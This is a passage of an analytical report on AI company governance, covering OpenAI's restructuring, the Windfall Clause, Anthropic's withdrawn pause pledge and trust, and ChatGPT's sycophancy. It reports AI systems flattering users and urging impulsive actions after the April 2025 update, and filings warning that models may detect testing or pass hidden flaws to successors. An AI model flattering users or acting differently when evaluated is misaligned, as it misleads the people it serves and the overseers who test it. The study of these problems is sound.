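This agreement is much firmer than the charter, because a San Francisco court can rule on disputes and neither side can end it alone. But the 21 days' notice would only give the attorney general time to go to court, not a veto. The foundation's board can also give up its Class N stock. And when the deal closed, the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves, since seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI promised that one more director would leave the company's board within a year.

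The new structure did bring in money. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that went into new shares and the foundation bought none, the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, while the stake's value rose to about $190 billion. The foundation keeps control, but its share of the gains shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to raise capital, and OpenAI was still losing more than it earned in the third quarter of 2026.

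### Whether the public gained or lost

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues for the deal in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and has started with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Under the cap, it might have waited decades for its money. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware Senator Chris Coons welcomed an arrangement that kept the nonprofit in control and gave the company the flexibility to compete.

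How much the foundation gave up depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose investors and employees had capped claims totaling $1 trillion (an illustrative figure), and OpenAI paid them in full before the nonprofit received anything. The table leaves out the warrant and any later share sales.

| Total value OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% of the stock |
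|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better with stock than under the profit cap if OpenAI pays out less than about 1.35 times the capped claims, and worse if it pays out more. In 2019 OpenAI expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and employees. If that was right, the foundation gave up most of an enormous fortune for a smaller one that it can use earlier, though the warrant would return some of what it gave up.

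Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, objects to the deal because he considers the nonprofit's power "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there is no evidence it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did remove Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, which tends to support Weissman's view. A board may have the legal right to overrule a company and still be unable to do it if the staff and investors won't accept its decision.

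Both readings are partly right. The foundation got a larger and more usable stake if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company. But it gave up most of its claim if one company earns a large part of the world's income, which is the case the founders were worried about. It isn't obvious that the cap would have made that future a good one. It would have stopped investors from taking all the gains, but it gave the public no say in how to use them. Eight directors, whom voters could not have removed, would have decided how to spend $9 trillion.

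### The lawsuits and the share offering

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now competes with it through SpaceX, sued to undo the change. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. On May 18, 2026, a federal court in California dismissed these claims because he had filed them too late (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that if jurors found the claim late, they were to skip the verdict form's question of whether OpenAI had breached its charitable trust. So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

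Musk said he would appeal, but by October he had not formally done so. His remaining claims in California concern competition law, and the judge has appointed a mediator. In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of shutting rival chatbots out of the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives March 15, 2027 as the trial date for that case. Neither the remaining California claims nor the iPhone case could bring back the cap.

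OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September it ruled out listing that year, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to safety. The safety concern may be sincere, but OpenAI had already said in June that some of its plans were probably easier for a private company. On November 4 its president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. A listing would make the foundation's shares much easier to sell, which would strengthen the "usable stake" argument. It would also bring in many new shareholders whose interests OpenAI's directors must ignore whenever safety is at issue.

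### A promise made before anyone has won

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a milder commitment that many companies could sign. Each signatory promises to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate works like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The last column below gives the payment on a profit of $2 trillion, or 2% of a world output of $100 trillion.

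| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in that bracket | Payment at a profit of $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $209 billion a year, which is 0.209% of world output and about 10.5% of its profit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both still making operating losses in late 2026, would owe nothing.

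While nobody knows which company will win, each can promise a fortune that it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, signing would cost $649 million in expected present value, only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that directors could legally agree to this for the same reason that they can grant stock options, which cost little when granted but may turn out to be worth billions.

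This opportunity has been closing. *The Windfall Clause* puts the present cost at $64.9 billion if the windfall does arrive. For a company with a 20% chance of a windfall, the expected cost would be $13 billion, which is more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It would be higher still if the windfall came before 2060. The companies most likely to owe the money now have the strongest reason not to sign.

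Enforcement would be difficult even if they did. A company can reduce its reported profit by spending more on data centres, or move the profit to an affiliate that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and concede that the clause probably can't by itself deal with a company that deliberately breaks its word. A company earning 2% of the world's income would also be very hard to beat in court.

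Competitors who don't sign are less of a problem at first, because a signatory pays nothing while it is still losing money. Even when its profit equals 2% of world output, it keeps almost 90% of that profit, so investors have little reason to avoid it. But that also leaves it with almost as much to gain from racing as before. The disadvantage grows as profit rises. If its profit equaled 20% of world output, the company would owe about 34% of it, and a rival that hadn't signed could invest that share in getting ahead. The clause might make the race less intense in another way, by making it less harmful to lose. If the winner's money goes to people in every country, governments have less reason to fear that a foreign company will win, and O'Keefe and colleagues hope for this effect.

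"The Windfall Clause" doesn't address what happens when a signatory changes its corporate form, and OpenAI's history shows the risk. The nonprofit was supposed to receive all returns above the cap, but its board unanimously agreed to accept stock instead. Only the attorneys general could bargain on the public's behalf. A windfall clause would need to name a recipient that the company doesn't control, bind any successor company, and let the recipient sue to enforce it. Without those terms, a board could negotiate the clause away just as it became expensive.

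### Taxes, public funds and shares for everyone

A tax avoids several of these problems, because it applies to every company a country can reach, whether or not the company agrees. At the US federal rate of 21%, the company in the example would owe $420 billion on its $2 trillion profit, about twice as much as under the Windfall Clause. But the money would go to one government, and most of the world's people would have no claim on it. Legislators would also have to pass the tax, whereas a company can adopt the clause just by signing it. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the Windfall Clause as a middle way when taxes can't capture the profits of a few dominant developers.

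A public wealth fund would instead own shares in AI companies and spend the returns on citizens or pay them out directly. A fund with 10% of the same company would receive $200 billion a year if the company paid out all of its profit, close to the Windfall Clause payment. The fund would also gain when the share price rose, even in years when the company reported no profit, so it would be harder to cheat the fund with accounting. The public pays for its gains in advance if the state has to buy the shares at the market price, while the companies' current owners pay if the state takes the shares as a tax. Giving the shares to individual citizens keeps officials from controlling the money, but people who need cash will sell early, and ownership could become concentrated again. Any of these schemes could also make governments dependent on AI revenue and reluctant to restrain the companies that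 provide it.

OpenAI has moved towards this sort of solution without choosing a specific one. In the April 2026 principles, Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. OpenAI (2026) made universal prosperity one of five principles in its public policy agenda that June. Looking to governments makes sense because neither the old cap nor the foundation's stake ever bound OpenAI's rivals. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because suggesting that governments consider new models costs it nothing now, whereas the cap made it harder to raise money.

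Altman puts more weight on sharing the technology itself. He wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", so that a few companies don't hold all the power. Broad access could help a great deal to prevent that if people can use AI to compete with large companies or to check what governments are doing. But OpenAI would still run the models, set the price and decide who may use them, and its customers would have no vote on those decisions.

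## Anthropic's pause pledge, from 2023 to its stock market listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, and started a rival company in 2021. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, nine months before it sold shares to the public.

### What Anthropic promised

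The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave an attacker little help beyond what a search engine could provide. A model reached Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model.

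Each level required safeguards, some to protect the model's parameters from theft and others to keep customers from misusing the model. Anthropic would test for the next level's warning signs at least every three months, and whenever its computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

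A pledge like this makes safety work a condition for growth. Suppose the next model would earn $1 billion a month and its safeguards are three months late. Under the pledge, the delay costs $3 billion, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much to finish on time. Without the pledge, late safeguards cost the company nothing unless something goes wrong. But the incentive exists only if the company expects to keep the pledge, and Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

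Anthropic did act on the policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the Level 3 security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated theft by insiders.

### How the promise weakened

The biggest early revision was version 2.0, in October 2024. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, describes it as replacing clear numerical limits with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, responded within a week by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which moved the company from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

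In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would also admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. So 16 months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the pledge already depended on what rivals did.

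Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with regular Risk Reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious but nonbinding" goals. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads among the top US companies are so short that very little of the promise remains.

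The newsletter points out that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step, and that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. This is weak evidence that money was the cause, because Anthropic's valuation rose throughout the period and a revision at almost any date would have fit the pattern.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

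Gan's model suggests that one company's restraint would still help a lot, but Gan assumes that all developers are equally dangerous. If Anthropic is much safer than the companies that would take over its customers and staff, its restraint would help less and might even do harm. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge impartially.

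### The exits in rivals' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have written similar exceptions into their safety policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

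Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

These clauses have some logic. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to provide it. But the clauses can also reinforce each other. Suppose a careless company releases a poorly protected model. OpenAI could loosen its requirements while staying a little stricter than that company, and Google could loosen its own because the industry hasn't adopted Google's recommendations. Neither would have broken a promise, but all the models would be less safe than their makers planned.

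In theory, a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts because each company knows that if it breaks away, its rival will race. A company that promised to hold back whatever happened would give up that deterrent. But the threat works only if everyone knows what counts as breaking away and can see it quickly. OpenAI and Google each left themselves to judge whether a rival has broken away first, and each has a commercial reason to conclude that one has.

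### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that could hold its managers to their promises. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the Trust would choose one of five directors at first, later two, and then three.

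By October 2026 the Trust could choose four of seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Dario Amodei broke ties, so his side could have won a vote split along those lines.

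The Trust kept its four seats after the listing. According to the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Public investors can't outvote either the Trust or the founders.

| Decision | Who has the power after the listing |
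|---|---|
| Electing and removing four of the seven directors | The Trust |
| Electing the other three | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders |
| Replacing the chief executive | The board, so the Trust only through the directors it elects |
| Delaying or cancelling a model's release | Managers and the board |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. Its disclosed powers also do not include halting a release, which the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can do. The Trust does advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It also chose both members of the board's own safety and risk committee, whom The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis,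 and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't check all the ways someone could change or dissolve the Trust.

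Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, and its stated purpose is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legally protects directors who choose a costly delay, but it doesn't require them to delay. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors weigh that purpose against profit, so members of the public whom Anthropic's models endanger cannot. In a listed company, owning $2 million of stock is enough to sue.

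The structure does protect Anthropic from impatient investors, and the listing gave it plenty of cash. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and planned another $26 billion of private sales. Together, these would raise about $105 billion before fees. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion at the end of September, and The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments for the next 12 months at $69.8 billion. I think it could easily afford a pause of several months.

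Anthropic could not afford to fall behind permanently. Its spending commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Customers pay mostly by use, while many of its costs are fixed. The founders also have money at stake, and sold about $1.9 billion of shares in the listing.

The protection that makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down, and so to avoid losing control of AI, also makes it easier for a small group to rule if Anthropic wins the race. Seven founders and a handful of trustees who choose their own successors would control a company that might be far ahead of everyone else. They might use that position well, but nobody outside the company could vote them out.

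### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. The threat of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to list every risk it can think of, so a warning that something may happen does not mean the company plans to do it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on stock market listings who points out that long lists are common.

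Anthropic told investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurt shareholders in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. This allows for a long safety delay, but Anthropic did not commit to one. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, only as part of an industry-wide effort. However, Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals do.

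Anthropic disclosed less about what it spends on safety, and gave no total in a draft that Reuters saw. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and said the company must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic had separately put safety's share of its AI research computing at about 6% in a sample week in July. The figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, but it makes it hard to describe safety as a large part of the company's research effort.

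Anthropic also said that it regularly has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will spot every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the draft, it wrote that models may detect when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This weakens any pause rule that depends on tests, because if the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company would not know it had reached the point at which it promised to stop.

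The most worrying admissions are about using Claude to build the next Claude. CBS News reports that, according to the filing, models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that it had previously been slow to notice a large acceleration in its own research, and could be again. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates long passages of it. Anthropic wrote that, based on internal measurements and what it expects of its next models, it might soon reach the threshold in its scaling policy for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. It judged that no existing model had crossed that threshold.

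Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its scaling policy to guarantee this, which would strengthen a policy that the company can also weaken. Sceptics could answer that saying a product may soon improve itself appeals to investors. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an acceleration is harder to dismiss as advertising, since it makes the company look less in control.

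According to thezvi, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as its core business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the company's commercial reason to keep going is strongest where a pause would matter most. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic listed competitive pressure among the forces that could pull it away from its mission.

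### The race to the top

Anthropic's broader defence is that its example makes other companies safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a race to the top and describes how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice X, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few people have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

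The argument is that when Anthropic adopts a practice, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals then copy the practice to stop losing them. Anthropic's published research can spread more directly, because other companies can use it.

Researchers are the people most likely to reward a safe company, since they understand the technology and can choose between employers. But Amodei's evidence is his own recollection of candidates who accepted his offers, which leaves out those who chose a rival for the money or the computing power. Also, a rival that is "interested" in a practice may not have adopted it.

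Customers give AI companies a weaker incentive to guard against catastrophe. Businesses reward some kinds of safety, because they want a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, but each gains almost nothing from a lower risk of a global catastrophe. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to people disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's. He also mentions customers' concerns about how one Anthropic model retained data. None of this suggests that customers choose mainly by how careful a company is about catastrophe.

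The record of copying is mixed.

| Practice | Early adopter | What other developers did | Other pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | The UK government asked for policies in 2023, and 16 companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in 2024 |
| System card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | OpenAI, with GPT-4 in March 2023 | Anthropic and Google publish similar reports, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 first came out without one | Researchers had promoted shorter "model cards" since 2018 |
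| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised to match it | The White House Accord encouraged similar steps |
| Promise to pause | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted weaker or conditional versions | Little |
| Independent trust that elects most of the board | Anthropic, 2023 | No leading rival copied it, though OpenAI already had a nonprofit in control | Little |

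Scaling policies are the best evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, because rivals adopted similar ones within months. But governments were also asking for such policies, so it is impossible to tell how much of the copying was due to competition for recruits. System cards spread too, though Anthropic copied those from OpenAI. Their spread still supports the idea of a race to the top, but not the claim that Anthropic has to lead it.

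Rivals have mostly copied practices that require them to publish something. They have been much slower to copy practices that could stop them from training a model or take control away from their managers. Embedding evaluators is more demanding than publishing because it lets outsiders see a company's secrets. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on this is encouraging, though promising to admit evaluators is easier than acting on what they find.

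Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. This restraint did not spread to its competitors. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the industry. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later.

### The cost of another competitor

The most serious objection to Anthropic's strategy is that even a safety-minded company adds a competitor. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

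Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good the example would have to do. In the model, a third developer would have to persuade everyone to spend five times as much of their computing on safety just to offset the risk added by its own entry. The required increase is smaller for a fourth or fifth developer, whose entry adds much less risk. Anthropic can reasonably argue that Google, OpenAI and others would have raced without it, but it has been one of the top few companies rather than a marginal fifth, and its models have repeatedly advanced the frontier.

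The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes another of Anthropic's replies, that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. This is partly right, since researchers can't study the flaws of a model that doesn't exist, and stronger models can help with the research. But it only justifies building strong models at some point, not as early as possible. Building them early just brings the danger forward unless the company uses the extra capability to improve safety faster than the danger grows.

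Rivals may also copy a standard that is too low. SaferAI rated Anthropic's risk management "weak" even while the pause pledge was in force. If other companies match that standard and regulators treat it as good practice, the race to the top could stop well short of safety. Amodei answers that Anthropic can keep improving and pull others along. That became harder to believe in 2026, when Anthropic weakened the most demanding part of its policy because other companies hadn't matched it.

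Companies that are careless about safety can still attract investors. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, although its AI business had released Grok 4 without a system card. Its investors were also buying a rocket business, so this doesn't prove that they ignore AI safety. Anthropic told its investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, and that its approach might not fully mitigate the resulting risks.

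Amodei still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also accepts that example and persuasion alone are no longer enough because AI is advancing so quickly. In his essay, he asks for legislation to test, audit and pace every frontier developer, so that a careful company would no longer have to choose between slowing down and keeping up.

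## ChatGPT: how revenue shapes what an assistant is trained to do

Commercial incentives affect what AI systems are like as well as how fast companies build them. ChatGPT is the clearest example because it has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of them on free or cheap plans, and OpenAI needs them to keep coming back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising beneath ChatGPT's answers.

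### The update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model. The new version praised people and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it.

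OpenAI trains a model in three stages. The model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, then to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it. Much of the model's character depends on how OpenAI weights these signals.

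The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 4 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 6. The answer loses 3 points overall if user ratings count for 10% of the total, but it gains 1 point if they count for half, in which case the model learns to flatter.

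The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' vague doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

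By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious because many users had shared screenshots of absurdly flattering replies, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The A/B test may have missed the problem because each person saw only their own conversations, and a compliment is pleasant until you see that many other people got the same one.

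In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between personalities. In its second post-mortem, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B test looked good. OpenAI enforces these promises itself, but it has taken at least one step against the problem. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes a reward signal designed to reduce sycophancy.

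Neither post-mortem mentions revenue, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted a flattering model. It wanted a model that people liked, which a company selling subscriptions would want anyway.

### How approval turns into flattery

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often collect a sample of human comparisons between two answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people are more likely to prefer answers that match their own views. A reward model learns this preference along with the others.

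Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual model of such comparisons, known as Bradley–Terry, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two answers' rewards. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers also add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by *e*^(gap/β). If the model starts out flattering half the time and β is 0.2, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.6, so it ends up flattering 88% of the time. At a β of 0.1 it flatters 98% of the time. The raters only had a 60–40 preference.

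*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether optimization initially pushes a model towards agreement depends on whether the agreeable answers it already gives tend to earn more reward than its other answers. The paper also proposes changing the training so that agreement can't rise, while keeping the result otherwise as close as possible to the usual one. Developers can therefore reduce flattery if they are willing to accept slightly less approval.

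RLHF may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. During the imitation stage, one model, OLMo 3, rose from 53% to 84% on a measure of flattery in personal advice.

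This puts more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples. It is consistent with OpenAI's account of its update, because the three open models didn't learn from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The example answers may also come from older models that had learned to please raters.

### What flattery does to people

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements, mostly about personal matters, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

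In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had told to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the approving version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with imagined conflicts, 75% of people who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

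These experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral version, so they don't show that a flattering assistant is worse than no assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without an assistant, and its results are much more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and for about two-thirds of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 before choosing. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, bringing those who had leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people more accurate on questions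 with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite effect on people's choices.

A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic moved people less than the ordinary one, but it still didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot did. People also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. So customers may want only so much flattery, and companies may already be near that limit.

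Both sets of findings can be true. Someone deciding how to invest has little pride at stake and learns something from opposing arguments even if the assistant plays them down, whereas someone who has hurt a friend wants to hear that the friend was at fault. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved, and those are the conversations in which an assistant has the most to gain by pleasing the user.

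Developers seem to have removed the extreme flattery of April 2025, but ordinary flattery hasn't clearly declined since then. The 49% figure describes old models, because an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper (2025) dates their tests to March–August 2025. But Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models got worse and then recovered, with average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a small improvement in Anthropic's own audits, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

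### Heavy use and dependence

Flattery can bring people back, and a company may also profit when they come to depend on its assistant. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied dependence in a four-week experiment with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

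People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for how they had started. But people chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

People spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of time, they were less dependent than people who used text. This advantage faded with heavy use, and because the voice affected how long people talked, adjusting for time makes the comparison less reliable. The study gives reason to worry about very heavy users, who were a small minority, but it doesn't show that an engaging assistant is harmful in itself.

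### Advertising arrives

In May 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The company needed money, and Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) describes how it softened its position. By April 2025, leaked internal forecasts projected $1 billion in revenue from free users in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029.

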